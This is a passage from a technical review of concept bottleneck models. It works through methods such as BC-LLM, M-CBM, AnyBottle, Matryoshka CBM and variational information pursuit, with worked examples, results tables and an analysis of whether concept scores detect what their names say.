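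The earlier preprint, *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), used a different rule. It measured the branch's share of the contributions to each class's total and stopped when this share no longer fell. That version ended with 9 to 16 concepts. But a branch can have a large share even if it only repeats what the concepts already provide. Zabounidis et al. (2026), in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, found significant overlap of this kind on five datasets. Comparing the accuracy of two separately trained models avoids the problem, because a branch that only repeats the concepts adds no accuracy.

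Neither rule prevents leakage. BERT has already learned to separate the classes, and the main experiments train the concept scores and label predictions together. A dozen graded scores could therefore carry most of the label information regardless of what the concepts mean, and the concept bank would appear complete. Testing random words as concepts would show how much this matters.

Alshami and colleagues test completeness by deleting concepts from a trained model and measuring how quickly its performance declines. On CUB, models restricted to yes/no concepts declined fastest, while models with richer concept representations were less sensitive to the deletions. A slow decline could suggest redundancy, but Alshami and colleagues also connect it with leakage, since label information spread over many scores remains when a few are removed.

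### One update in BC-LLM

BC-LLM replaces concepts as well as adding them. Each concept is a yes/no question, such as "Does the note mention the patient smoking?", which a language model answers for every input. The answer may be a probability if the model is uncertain. The bank always contains K concepts, and the final layer is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the answers into a probability for the label.

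BC-LLM estimates how probable each set of K concepts is given the data, rather than searching for one best set. This posterior probability combines a prior, which is how plausible the set was before seeing the data, with how well the set predicts the labels. The language model supplies the prior through the questions it tends to suggest as concepts. Because the possible questions are endless, BC-LLM moves from set to set by changing one concept at a time.

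Before it starts, the language model writes at least ten short phrases about each input, such as "red head". One update then has five steps:

1. Remove one of the K concepts, and split the data at random into two halves, S and R.
2. On S, train a model to predict the label from the remaining concepts and the phrases. The phrases with the largest weights suggest what the remaining concepts miss.
3. Give these phrases to the language model. Ask for ten candidate questions and how probable it considers each one.
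4. Have the language model answer the candidate questions for every input.
5. Pick a candidate at random, favouring those that the language model considers probable and that predict the labels in R well. Then either accept it or put the old concept back.

The acceptance rule is easiest to see with a single candidate. Let p(R | S, c) be the probability that a model with concept set c assigns to the labels in R after learning from S. BC-LLM accepts the new set with probability

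α = min{1, p(R | S, new set)/p(R | S, old set)}.

Suppose one of the concepts for telling cardinals from summer tanagers is "Is the bird on a branch?", and the language model proposes "Does the bird have a crest?" instead. If the natural logarithm of p(R | S, c) is −30 with the branch question and −12 with the crest question, BC-LLM always accepts the change. A later update might propose replacing the crest question with one about the beak, for which the logarithm is −14. The new value of p(R | S, c) is e⁻² times the old one, so BC-LLM accepts this slightly worse question about 14% of the time. Occasionally accepting worse questions lets the method visit sets of concepts roughly in proportion to their probability. If a concept is in 70% of the visited sets, its estimated probability is 70%.

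The rule is a version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to calculate directly. The full acceptance ratio is

[p(new set | S, R) × Q(old concept)]/[p(old set | S, R) × Q(new concept)],

where Q is the probability that the language model proposes a concept. For a fixed choice of the other concepts, p(set | S, R) is proportional to p(R | S, set) × p(concept | S). If the language model proposes concepts in exact proportion to p(concept | S), these factors cancel, leaving the ratio in α.

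The method's main idea is to split the data. If the language model were given none of the labels, most of its suggestions would be irrelevant and the rule would reject them. If it were given all the labels and the method assumed it weighed that evidence correctly, the terms in α would cancel, so α would always be 1 and the method would accept every suggestion. Giving the model half the data informs its suggestions and leaves the other half as independent evidence for testing them.

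### What the proof covers

Language models don't update their beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires, so the cancellation is only approximate. Feng and colleagues therefore prove a second result that doesn't need it. Let

L(c) = max over θ of E[log p(Y | X, θ, c)],

where X is an input, Y its label and θ the weights of the final layer. L(c) measures how well the concept set c can predict labels in general, with the best possible weights. The theorem says that as the number of training examples grows, the share of time BC-LLM spends in the long run on the set with the highest L tends to 1.

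The evidence against a worse set of concepts grows with the number of examples n, so the chance of moving from the best set to a worse one shrinks exponentially in n. The language model's chance of suggesting a good concept doesn't shrink as n grows. With enough data, BC-LLM therefore keeps reaching the best set and hardly ever leaves it.

This requires several assumptions, three of which matter most here:

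- Whatever concepts are already in place, the best one to add belongs to the best set, and the language model suggests it with at least some fixed probability η. The language model may make many bad suggestions, but it can't be blind to a concept that matters.
- One set is better than all the others by a clear margin, apart from the order of its concepts.
- No concept in a set is redundant, in the sense that its answers are a fixed combination of the others' answers.

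The theorem also takes the language model's answers as the definition of each concept, so although the proof allows for bad concept suggestions, it doesn't account for misread images. If the model regularly mistakes ruffled feathers for a crest, BC-LLM may still converge on the crest question, because the mistaken answers predict the label.

The argument also doesn't establish how long convergence takes. It guarantees a chance of at least ηᴷ of reaching the best set in one pass over the K concepts, which is one in 10,000 when η = 0.1 and K = 4. Feng and colleagues use five passes, and they speed up the search by first choosing concepts greedily. The bound is very pessimistic, but the evidence that five passes are enough comes from experiments.

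### Results on birds and clinical notes

In the first experiment, Feng and colleagues divided the species in CUB into families, which gave 37 tasks. They set K to the number of species in each family, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 10. They didn't tell the language model that the labels were bird species. The table shows mean accuracy with two language models.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
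|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 68.0% | 66.5% |
| Concepts suggested once, from the phrases | 64.0% | 58.3% |
| Concepts added from misclassified examples | 53.8% | 64.0% |
| 370 concepts from label-free CBM | 55.5% | – |

A model trained on the crowdworkers' attributes reached 65.8%, and a ResNet-50 with only its last layer retrained reached 66.4%. BC-LLM did best with both language models, but the confidence intervals are about 13 points wide and overlap for most of these methods. Learning from misclassified examples was ten points worse than a single round of suggestions with one language model and almost six points better with the other, so its performance seems to depend heavily on which language model is used.

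Feng and colleagues suggest that BC-LLM did better than the crowdworkers' attributes because it could consider concepts beyond those attributes. More consistent answers may also have helped, because the crowdworkers' labels were inconsistent.

The second experiment used real clinical notes with invented outcomes, so that the right concepts were known. A formula computed each outcome from five concepts: whether the note mentioned alcohol, smoking or recreational drugs, and whether it implied that the patient was unemployed or retired. BC-LLM had to find these concepts with K = 6. With 400 notes, it predicted the outcome as well as a model that had been given all five, and it found more of them than the other methods did.

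In the third, a hospital wanted to improve a model that used laboratory results and similar data to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted. The model had an AUC of 0.60. (AUC is the chance that a patient who was readmitted gets a higher risk score than one who wasn't, so guessing gives 0.5.) Adding four concepts that BC-LLM found in the discharge notes raised it to 0.64, compared with 0.59 for both other ways of finding concepts. With 500 test patients, the interval for BC-LLM is 0.58 to 0.70, so the gain could be due to chance. Four clinicians rated how relevant the concepts were to readmission on a scale from 1 to 3. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and no other method's averaged more than 2.1.

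### What uncertainty over sets says about redundancy

In the experiment with invented outcomes, many versions of the smoking question appeared across BC-LLM's sets. Feng and colleagues consider this desirable, because the right wording can't be determined from the data. An ordinary CBM has to divide the weight between redundant concepts or drop one. BC-LLM usually puts them in different sets, because each set has room for only four or six concepts and including both would waste a place.

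The probability of a single concept can therefore be misleading. If ten wordings of the smoking question are equally good, each may appear in only a tenth of the sets, even though every set contains one of them. In the readmission model, "history of drug use" has a probability of 0.76 and "substance dependence" only 0.06. Dependence could still be relevant, because the question about drug use probably covers most of the same patients. A better measure is the share of sets that contain at least one question from a group of similar ones.

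These probabilities are also rough. The published probabilities for the readmission model are all multiples of 1/17, so they apparently come from 17 sets of concepts. Each set differs from the previous one by at most one concept, so the 17 sets provide much less information than 17 independent sets would. Feng and colleagues recommend more passes, around ten, when the probabilities themselves matter.

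Redundancy also violates the theorem's assumption that one set is clearly best. Two equally good wordings of the same concept give two best sets. The invented outcomes depend on five facts, but K was 6, so any sixth concept is as good as any other. We would then expect BC-LLM to keep moving between the tied sets, as Feng and colleagues observed for smoking.

The spare sixth place shows that BC-LLM doesn't determine how many concepts a task needs. A user could look for places whose concept keeps changing between unrelated questions and reduce K. A Bayesian method could also treat K as unknown and estimate it along with the other unknowns, but BC-LLM doesn't do this. Feng and colleagues intend BC-LLM for at most about 20 concepts.

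A small K doesn't guarantee a short explanation either, because BC-LLM averages the predictions of all the concept sets it keeps. Each readmission model uses four concepts, but Feng and colleagues list ten that appear across the sets, and a reader would need to consider all ten to understand the averaged prediction.

### Extracting concepts from a trained network

All the methods that rely on a language model assume that it can eventually suggest the right concept. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), De Santis and colleagues reject this approach because a concept chosen in advance may not predict the label, or may be impossible to learn from the images. Language models proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report" for a dataset of skin lesions, for example. A trained network may also use features that nobody would think to list. For example, researchers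 have extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

Their system, M-CBM, finds the concepts first and names them afterwards:

1. Train an ordinary classifier without concepts.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on its embeddings. This is a small network that rebuilds each embedding from a few active units out of a larger number, so that each unit ideally responds to one feature.
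3. Discard units that are rarely active, as long as this hardly affects the classifier's predictions.
4. For each remaining unit, show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Ask what the unit responds to, and merge units whose names are almost identical.
5. Have GPT-4.1 mark each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and train a new concept layer on these labels. Then train a sparse final layer.

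Step 5 is necessary because the name in step 4 is only a guess. If GPT-4.1 misinterprets a unit, the new layer still learns from images labelled according to the name.

The number of concepts depends partly on the data. Starting from 512 units, M-CBM kept 278 concepts for CUB but only 73 for the skin lesions. For ImageNet, it kept 2,648 of 8,192 units. De Santis and colleagues limited the number of units because labelling costs about 14 cents per concept. Stammer and colleagues' AnyBottle starts from a similar pool but adds concepts one at a time, each chosen to explain the model's current failures.

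De Santis and colleagues compared accuracy at equal explanation size, with about five contributing concepts per class (an NCC of 5). To avoid label leakage, they used the version of VLG-CBM that checks every concept on every image. DN-CBM also extracts its concepts with a sparse autoencoder, but from CLIP.

| | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
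| VLG-CBM, every image checked | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly |
| DN-CBM, larger CLIP | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

M-CBM is the most accurate on all three datasets. It comes within about four points of the original classifier on ImageNet but falls almost seven points short on the skin lesions. DN-CBM's poor results suggest that extracted concepts may have to come from a network that has learned the task. M-CBM's lead shrinks when explanations can be longer. Averaged over NCCs from 5 to 30, it leads VLG-CBM on CUB by 1.9 points instead of 4.6, and at NCCs of about 10 and above it does little better than the same system with random words as concepts.

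De Santis and colleagues tested whether the concepts were learnable by comparing the models' concept scores with automatic labels on test images. On CUB, the average AUC was 0.90 for M-CBM's concepts and 0.62 for VLG-CBM's. The worst tenth of VLG-CBM's concepts averaged 0.46, which is no better than guessing.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of where the concepts came from, because the images were also labelled differently. M-CBM used GPT-4.1, whereas VLG-CBM used Grounding DINO, which may be less reliable, as De Santis and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer test would also use GPT-4.1 to label images for the concepts the language model guessed, with the same number of concepts and images. If M-CBM still did better, the difference would be due to the guesses themselves. Even then, extraction could only find concepts that the original classifier had learned, including any misleading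 shortcuts, while a language model can suggest features that the classifier overlooked.

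## Can each prediction use only as many concepts as it needs?

A concept bank has to be large enough for the hardest distinctions in a dataset, but most images don't depend on those distinctions. A red head is almost enough to identify a red-headed woodpecker, while two species of brown sparrow may differ only in a combination of small details. If a model uses the same number of concepts for both, its explanation will be too long for the woodpecker or too short for the sparrows.

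Several systems therefore let the number of concepts vary between predictions. AnyBottle, which Stammer and colleagues published in October 2026, first builds a bank of concepts for the task. For each image, it works through the bank in order and stops as soon as its prediction is confident.

### A pool of concepts without names

AnyBottle gets its candidate pool from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network M-CBM also uses. The backbone produces a 512-number embedding for each small image patch. The autoencoder has 8,192 units, each with a direction in the embedding space. For each patch, it activates about 12 units and approximates the embedding by adding up their directions, each multiplied by its unit's strength.

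The units tend to specialise in things that recur across images, such as fur or wheels, but they have no names because the autoencoder learns them without concept labels. Each unit is a candidate concept, and its score for an image is its highest activation in any patch.

A second network, the teacher, guides the selection. It is an ordinary classifier on the same backbone and uses no concepts. The concept model is its student, and AnyBottle looks for a small set of concepts that can reproduce the teacher's outputs.

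### One round of selection

Each round adds one concept:

1. Fit the teacher's outputs with a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far, plus a constant. The part that the fit misses is the residual, R.
2. Take the 200 images with the largest residuals.
3. In each image, find the patches that matter to the teacher's output for the correct class but not to the student's. These are the blind spots.
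4. List the concepts that are active in the blind spots. Drop any that occur in fewer than three images, and keep the 30 that are strongest and most widespread.
5. Score each remaining concept by ‖cᵀR‖/‖c‖, where c lists its scores over all the images. Add the concept with the highest score.
6. Retrain the student on the larger set.

In an invented example with four photographs and one class, the teacher's output for "cardinal" is 3 for each of two cardinals and 0 for a scarlet tanager and a goldfinch. The bank has one concept so far, "red plumage". (The concepts have names here only to make the example readable.)

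| Photograph | Teacher | Red plumage | Residual | Pointed crest | Scarlet feathers | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cardinal | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scarlet tanager | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Goldfinch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score in step 5 | | | | 1.41 | 0 | 0.71 |

The best fit gives every red bird an output of 2, which is too low for the cardinals and too high for the tanager. "Pointed crest" explains most of this error, so it gets the highest score. "Scarlet feathers" repeats "red plumage" and scores zero. Any concept that repeats a chosen concept, or a fixed combination of chosen concepts, also scores zero, because a least-squares fit leaves no error that such a concept could explain. Near-duplicates score low but can still be selected. For texts, where the pool of concepts is much larger, Stammer and colleagues added a separate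 filter against them.

AnyBottle stops selecting when no good candidate remains, the student comes within 0.1 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy on held-out images, progress stalls, or the number of rounds reaches a fixed limit. It then returns to the round with the best held-out accuracy.

On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added a concept for toothed chains, which helped identify chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped identify golf balls.

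### Nested dropout

The concepts are selected roughly from most to least useful. But a final layer trained only on the whole bank can't reliably predict from just the first ten, because it may rely on the eleventh to cancel an error from the third.

Nested dropout solves this problem. At each training step it draws a length l, sets every concept after the l-th to zero, and trains the final layer to predict the label from the rest. The first concept is always kept, and the last is kept only when l is the full length. The final layer therefore has to work with short lists of concepts as well as long ones. To classify an image, the model adds concepts in order until the probability of its top class passes a threshold.

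On a dataset of ten animals and ten machines, two concepts were enough to classify a photograph of a gorilla with more than 90% confidence. A boxer dog, from a dataset of dog breeds, needed three. For a polar bear, labelled "ice bear" in ImageNet, confidence passed 50% only after five concepts and reached 95% after 14.

These counts appear to include only the concepts that are active in the image. Leaving inactive concepts out of the explanation is reasonable, because they score zero and add nothing to any class's total. But the model goes through the concepts in the same order for every image, so it may pass many inactive ones before it reaches the gorilla's second active concept. Someone who wanted to confirm that those concepts were absent would have to check more than two.

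The gorilla and the polar bear come from a set of examples that the model classified correctly. A model can also be confident in a wrong answer, and these examples don't show how often that makes it stop early.

### How many concepts each task took

The table compares AnyBottle with a version that adds concepts at random from the same pool. The accuracy columns give the difference from the teacher in percentage points.

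| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Accuracy | Concepts, random | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |
| Average | | 145 | −0.4 | 231 | −2.1 |

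The number of classes is a poor predictor of the number of concepts. Classifying seven kinds of skin lesion took more than twice as many concepts as classifying 102 kinds of flower.

The first concepts in the list provide much of the accuracy. On the first three datasets in the table, 27 or fewer concepts are enough to reach 90% of the full bank's accuracy, while the skin lesion dataset needs 135. The 90% threshold is fairly loose, since a model that is 95% accurate with its full bank would meet it at 85.5%.

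On five of the six datasets, randomly chosen concepts match the teacher about as well as carefully chosen ones, much as random words classify well once there are enough of them. Careful selection mostly makes the bank smaller, and it greatly improves accuracy only on the skin lesions. The average bank grows from 145 concepts to 166 without the filtering in step 4, to 191 if the search also ignores the blind spots, and to 231 with random choice.

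These numbers depend on several settings as well as the difficulty of the task. For the flowers, selection starts with one concept per class, so up to 102 of the 166 concepts were in the bank before the search for blind spots began. Stammer and colleagues also adjusted the autoencoder to each dataset, and without this step the flowers needed 404 concepts. When they replaced the graded scores with yes/no values, Imagenette needed 90 concepts instead of 34, so the extra information in graded scores helps keep the banks small.

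AnyBottle also works on text. It used about 94 concepts to sort news articles into four topics and 100 to sort sentences from medical abstracts into five roles, and it almost exactly matched the teacher's accuracy in both cases.

### A bank is only as good as its teacher

AnyBottle chooses concepts that reproduce the teacher's behaviour, even when the teacher relies on shortcuts. If the teacher identifies malignant lesions by the ruler that doctors place beside them, the bank will probably include the ruler. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that people can spot such shortcuts more easily in a short list. AnyBottle also can't select concepts that the autoencoder didn't learn.

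A weak teacher can make a task look simpler than it is. In one test on the medical sentences, the teacher was a small language model that named the role of each sentence without any training for the task. Its accuracy was about 28%, compared with 20% for guessing. AnyBottle stopped at 23 concepts and reached 43.8%, but a linear classifier on all the autoencoder's units reached 70.9%. The list was short because the target was low, and the pool held much more information relevant to the task.

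### A threshold for each concept

UCBM, the model by Schrodi and colleagues that uses an average of 21 concepts per image on ImageNet, varies the number without putting the concepts in order. Each concept j has a learned threshold oⱼ, and the final layer receives

max(0, sⱼ − oⱼ)

instead of the score sⱼ. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.2 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0. A penalty on these outputs during training pushes most of them to zero.

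This gate works less well when the classes look alike. On CUB, an average of 81 of the 200 concepts remain active for each photograph, compared with 51 of 1,825 on Places365. Removing both the gate and a dropout step that spreads predictions over more concepts raises accuracy by only 0.1 points on CUB, 0.6 on ImageNet and 1.0 on Places365.

### One model for several budgets

Sometimes the limit comes from the user, who may have time to check eight concepts but not a hundred. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, train one model that works with several bank sizes, named after the Russian dolls that fit inside one another. It uses the 112 attributes that crowdworkers labelled for CUB. Before training, the method puts them in order by repeatedly adding the concept c with the highest value of

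I(c; y) − average of I(c; s) over the concepts s already chosen.

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards concepts that reveal the species y, and the second penalises overlap with concepts already chosen. The model then learns a separate final layer for the first 8 concepts, the first 16, and so on. A smaller variant shares one set of weights among all sizes, so a user can stop at any number of concepts.

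| Concepts | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 | 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate final layers | 40.9% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 71.8% | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Shared weights | 38.3% | 61.7% | 69.3% | 71.3% | 72.7% | 72.9% |

A curve like this is more useful than a single recommended number. Going from 32 to 112 concepts adds only 1.4 points, so someone who has to check the concepts may well prefer 32. With 16 concepts, the flexible model scores lower than a model trained only for that number, which reached 65.8%.

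The penalty for overlapping with any one concept weakens as the method picks more concepts, because it is averaged over all earlier choices. It works on Chen and colleagues' example of "red breast" and "red chest" if the method considers the second right after the first. But by the twenty-first pick, an exact copy of the first concept would lose only a twentieth of its value for that overlap, and would beat the concept that the method actually picked. AnyBottle's residual compares a candidate with the whole set at once, so an exact copy scores zero in every round.

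Some of the other results also need caution:

- Chen and colleagues report that three corrections by hand bring accuracy close to perfect on CelebA, a dataset of faces where the label is whether the person is attractive. Their published ranking of the concepts begins with "Attractive", so the first correction gives the model the answer.
- The concept names in their CUB ranking are probably wrong. "Orange" bills come second, with a score that would require about half the species to have them, and none of the 112 names mentions brown, white or yellow. In CUB's own attribute list orange comes just before black, so the names seem to have slipped by one place. Accuracy would be the same either way.
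- They say that the number of concepts a person has to check grows only with the logarithm of the bank's size. If each level of the list is twice as long as the last, their theorem requires the share of images that need a given level to halve each time. The ratio they fitted on CUB is 0.96. If that is the ratio between levels, their formula makes the cost grow almost in proportion to the size of the bank.

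### Asking one question at a time

Variational information pursuit works like the game of twenty questions. Chan and colleagues use GPT-3 to write the concepts and CLIP to score them. One network looks at the answers so far and picks the next concept, and another predicts the class from the same answers. Training teaches the first network to choose the concept q with the highest

I(q; y | answers so far),

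which is the information it adds about the label y. The questions stop when one class is probable enough. Unlike AnyBottle's order, this one depends on the image. For a skyscraper, the model first asks about "partial cloud cover" and "thick fur texture", which separate buildings from animals. Later it gets to "light traffic" and "rectangular windows".

Chan and colleagues argue that the method needs no filters because it never chooses an uninformative concept. The argument works for duplicates, since asking whether a bird is small adds almost nothing once it is known to be tiny. It works less well for concepts that name a class. As they point out, "Is it a blue jay?" is a poor opening question, since with 200 equally common species the answer is nearly always no and gives only 0.05 bits. But if only the blue jay and one other equally likely species remain, the same question gives a full bit,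 the most that any yes/no question can. A chain of questions that ends with the name of the class explains very little, so class names still have to be filtered out.

On CIFAR-10, Chan and colleagues' method reached 86.8% accuracy with five questions, about the same as label-free CBM with 30 concepts. It fell behind on harder datasets, with 67.1% against 72.0% on ImageNet and 63.6% against 74.3% on CUB, which they attribute to noise in CLIP's answers. Their predictor is also a nonlinear network, so a reader can see how the class probabilities change after each answer but can't add up the answers' contributions as in a linear model.

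In *Bootstrapping Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Vision Models*, which presents a later version of the method, Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal (2024) call the answers a faithful explanation because the prediction depends on nothing else. The prediction does depend only on the scores the model receives, but whether a person can read those scores as answers to the questions depends on how well they match the questions' wording.

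### Following a class hierarchy

In the Concept Flow Models of Wang and Paschke, each branching point of a decision tree has its own small bank of concepts, so a prediction uses only the concepts along one path. They build the tree by averaging the CLIP embeddings of each class's images and repeatedly merging the most similar groups. A language model supplies the concepts. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path. For a cat, these could be 0.99 for "animal", 0.9 for "domesticated" and 0.8 for "cat", which multiply to about 0.71.

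The tree keeps irrelevant concepts out of the explanation. An ordinary CBM classified a photograph of a cat partly by "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". In the tree, those concepts belong to the vehicle branch, and it classified the cat by "fur texture", "pointed ears" and "sensory whiskers".

With the same 60 concepts in total on CIFAR-10, the tree reached 91.6% accuracy and LaBo 90.9%. On CUB, with 400 concepts, they reached 65.7% and 65.1%. Wang and Paschke report an NEC (non-zero weights per class) of 6.9 for the tree and 57.7 for LaBo on CIFAR-10, and of 109 and 358 on CUB. The 6.9 probably understates how many concepts a reader has to check, because the tree divides its 60 concepts among four branching points, an average of 15 each, and most paths pass through more than one.

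The length of the explanation depends on the class's position in the tree, so a clear photograph of a cat and a blurred one use the same concepts. Deeper trees also lower accuracy when the total number of concepts is fixed, because each branching point gets fewer concepts and errors accumulate along the path.

### Does the name come first or last?

Only two of these five systems use concepts from a language model.

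| System | Source of the concepts | What sets the number in use |
|---|---|---|
| AnyBottle | Sparse autoencoder, named afterwards | Confidence, in a fixed order |
| UCBM | The backbone's activations, named afterwards | A threshold for each concept |
| Matryoshka CBM | Attributes labelled by people | The user's budget |
| Variational information pursuit | GPT-3 | Confidence, in an order that depends on the answers |
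| Concept Flow Models | Language model | The path to the class |

A concept's source affects how a reader can use the explanation. A concept from a language model starts as a phrase, so the reader knows what would make its score wrong. Chan and colleagues' model mistook an airplane for a ship after giving "a nest" a positive score, though the picture showed no nest. Setting the score to −1 corrected the prediction.

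AnyBottle's concepts start as patterns of activation, and an AI agent names each one by guessing what it represents. The agent looks at the images that activate the concept most strongly, then tests its guess by generating or editing other images, for example by changing an object's colour. This takes up to 25 rounds per concept, which would be impractical for 8,192 units but is feasible for a few dozen.

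The names can still be wrong. One Imagenette concept is named "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but Stammer and colleagues note that it also responds to what are more plausibly chainsaw handles. A user who saw this name in the explanation for a chainsaw might set the concept's score to zero, removing good evidence for the right answer. Stammer and colleagues recommend checking the names before relying on them, and their explanations show example images beside each concept. A language model's concept has clear wording from the start, but its score may respond to something other than what the wording describes.

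## Do the concept scores detect what their names say?

A concept score is faithful if it measures the concept it is named after. The score for "red beak" should be high when the bird has a red beak and low when it doesn't. Schmalwasser and colleagues define this more precisely: a concept layer is faithful if no other choice of weights would make its scores match the true concept labels better, on average, over images from the task. Concept faithfulness concerns only the first half of the model, which computes the scores, and not the final layer, which uses them.

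Testing whether concept scores detect what their names say requires images with true concept labels. Benchmarks for language-model concepts rarely have them, because these systems are designed to avoid that labelling. For example, nobody has marked which photographs in CUB show each of LaBo's 10,000 phrases. Researchers get around this by generating images whose concepts they already know, or by replacing the language model's list with attributes that people have labelled.

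### Shapes with known concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues took the first route with a synthetic dataset called Elements. Each picture shows one object, such as a red striped square, on a white background, and the task is to name the object's combination of shape, colour and texture. There are 36 classes, so random guessing is right 2.8% of the time.

They trained concept layers on a frozen backbone, using labels from different sources, and then classified the pictures with two different final layers. One was trained on the concept scores, as in any CBM. The other, an oracle layer, applies the true rule from concepts to classes, so red, striped and square give the class "red striped square". The oracle layer can't adapt to the scores, so it works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

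| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned final layer | Oracle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned layer's accuracy is almost perfect in every row, even where the scores measure the named concepts poorly. The layer can decode the class from whatever information the scores contain, much as it can with random projections. The oracle layer's results show that the scores trained on Grounding DINO's labels are nearly useless as measurements of the named concepts.

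The 85% concept accuracy in that row is weak evidence of detection, because most concepts are absent from any one picture. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of shape, colour and texture, there are at least ten concepts, of which three apply to each picture. A layer that marked every concept absent would then be right at least 70% of the time but could not distinguish the classes. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but often failed to detect the other concepts, so its 85% probably comes largely from correctly marking concepts absent.

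CLIP has the opposite problem. Its concept accuracy is lower than "always absent" would get, yet the oracle layer is right more than half the time. Accuracy depends on the cut-off between present and absent, while the oracle layer presumably compares scores with one another. For a red square, red can score higher than blue even if both are on the same side of the cut-off and one is therefore misclassified, so neither measure is enough by itself.

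Geometric shapes on white backgrounds are also very different from the natural images Grounding DINO was trained on, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its missed detections to this difference. The 4% is therefore not an estimate of how well it would do on photographs of birds. But a learned final layer can hide a failure this complete in other settings too.

Learning concepts from images unlike those in the task can do similar damage, even when every label is right. Some CBMs learn a concept such as "striped" from a separate set of labelled images and then apply it to the task. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained the concept layer on abstract patterns, it was 98% accurate on those patterns but 77% accurate on the shapes. The model still reached 100% accuracy with the learned final layer, but only 21% with the oracle layer.

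This second problem is easier to detect because doing so requires no concept labels from the task. The test trains a classifier to distinguish the two collections by their embeddings. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the distance between the collections is about 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Across pairs of collections, this distance correlated with the concept layers' loss of accuracy at over 0.9 on the shapes and over 0.85 in a similar test on CUB.

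### Why random errors cancel and systematic ones don't

In the first row of the table, the concept layer was 98% accurate even though a quarter of its training labels were random noise. It agreed with those labels only 75% of the time, so it had learned to ignore the noise.

Suppose 1,000 photographs consist of 200 of boats on water, 200 of water without a boat, and 600 with neither. One labeller marks "boat" wherever there is water, an error that Schmalwasser and colleagues also use as an example. Another knows the right answers but flips a quarter of them at random. A concept layer can't memorise each photograph, so it learns roughly the average label for photographs that look alike.

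| | Boat on water | Water, no boat | Neither | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| "Boat" wherever there is water | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| A quarter flipped at random, on average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% |

Although the first labeller is right more often, the layer trained on its labels learns to detect water. With the second labeller, a cut-off at 0.5 gives the correct label for every group.

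The general condition follows from how training ends. Let c* be the true label of a concept, c̃ the label used in training, ĉ the layer's output and fⱼ the backbone's j-th activation. For a linear layer with the usual loss functions, training stops when the remaining errors are unrelated to every activation, so that E[(ĉ − c̃)fⱼ] = 0 for all j. It follows that

E[(ĉ − c*)fⱼ] = E[(c̃ − c*)fⱼ].

The layer is also the best fit to the true labels when the left side is zero, so it is faithful exactly when the right side is zero. The right side is zero if the labels are correct, or if their errors are uncorrelated with everything the backbone detects. In the example, we can calculate the right side for an activation that is 1 when there is water and 0 otherwise. The labeller who marks every stretch of water makes 200 errors in the same direction, so the right side is 200/1,000 = 0.2. Among the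 photographs with water, the random flips remove 50 true boat labels and add 50 false ones, so the errors cancel and the right side is 0.

Random flips, however, don't quite meet the condition. They turn present into absent and absent into present, so their errors are negatively correlated with the true labels. For an activation that is 1 only when there is a boat, the right side is −50/1,000, or −0.05. Flips do meet a weaker condition, that photographs with the concept still have a higher average label than those without it. The scores shrink towards the middle (0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0), but the yes/no answers stay the same. Schmalwasser and colleagues report practically no correlation for their flipped labels, perhaps because no single activation tracks a concept closely.

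The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO correlated with the activations on both the shapes and the 50 CUB attributes tested, so systematic errors aren't limited to synthetic pictures. But the size of the correlation is a poor guide to which labeller to use. It averaged 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion, but the order of the three labellers is reversed with the oracle layer.

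### Automatic labels against expert ones

Debole and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026) used the second approach. They gave LaBo, label-free CBM and VLG-CBM the same list of human-labelled concepts and compared all three with an ordinary CBM trained on those labels. The datasets were rendered 3D objects (42 concepts), celebrity faces (39) and CUB (the usual 112). The model predicts whether the picture contains a red pill in the first dataset, and whether the person is a man or a woman in the second.

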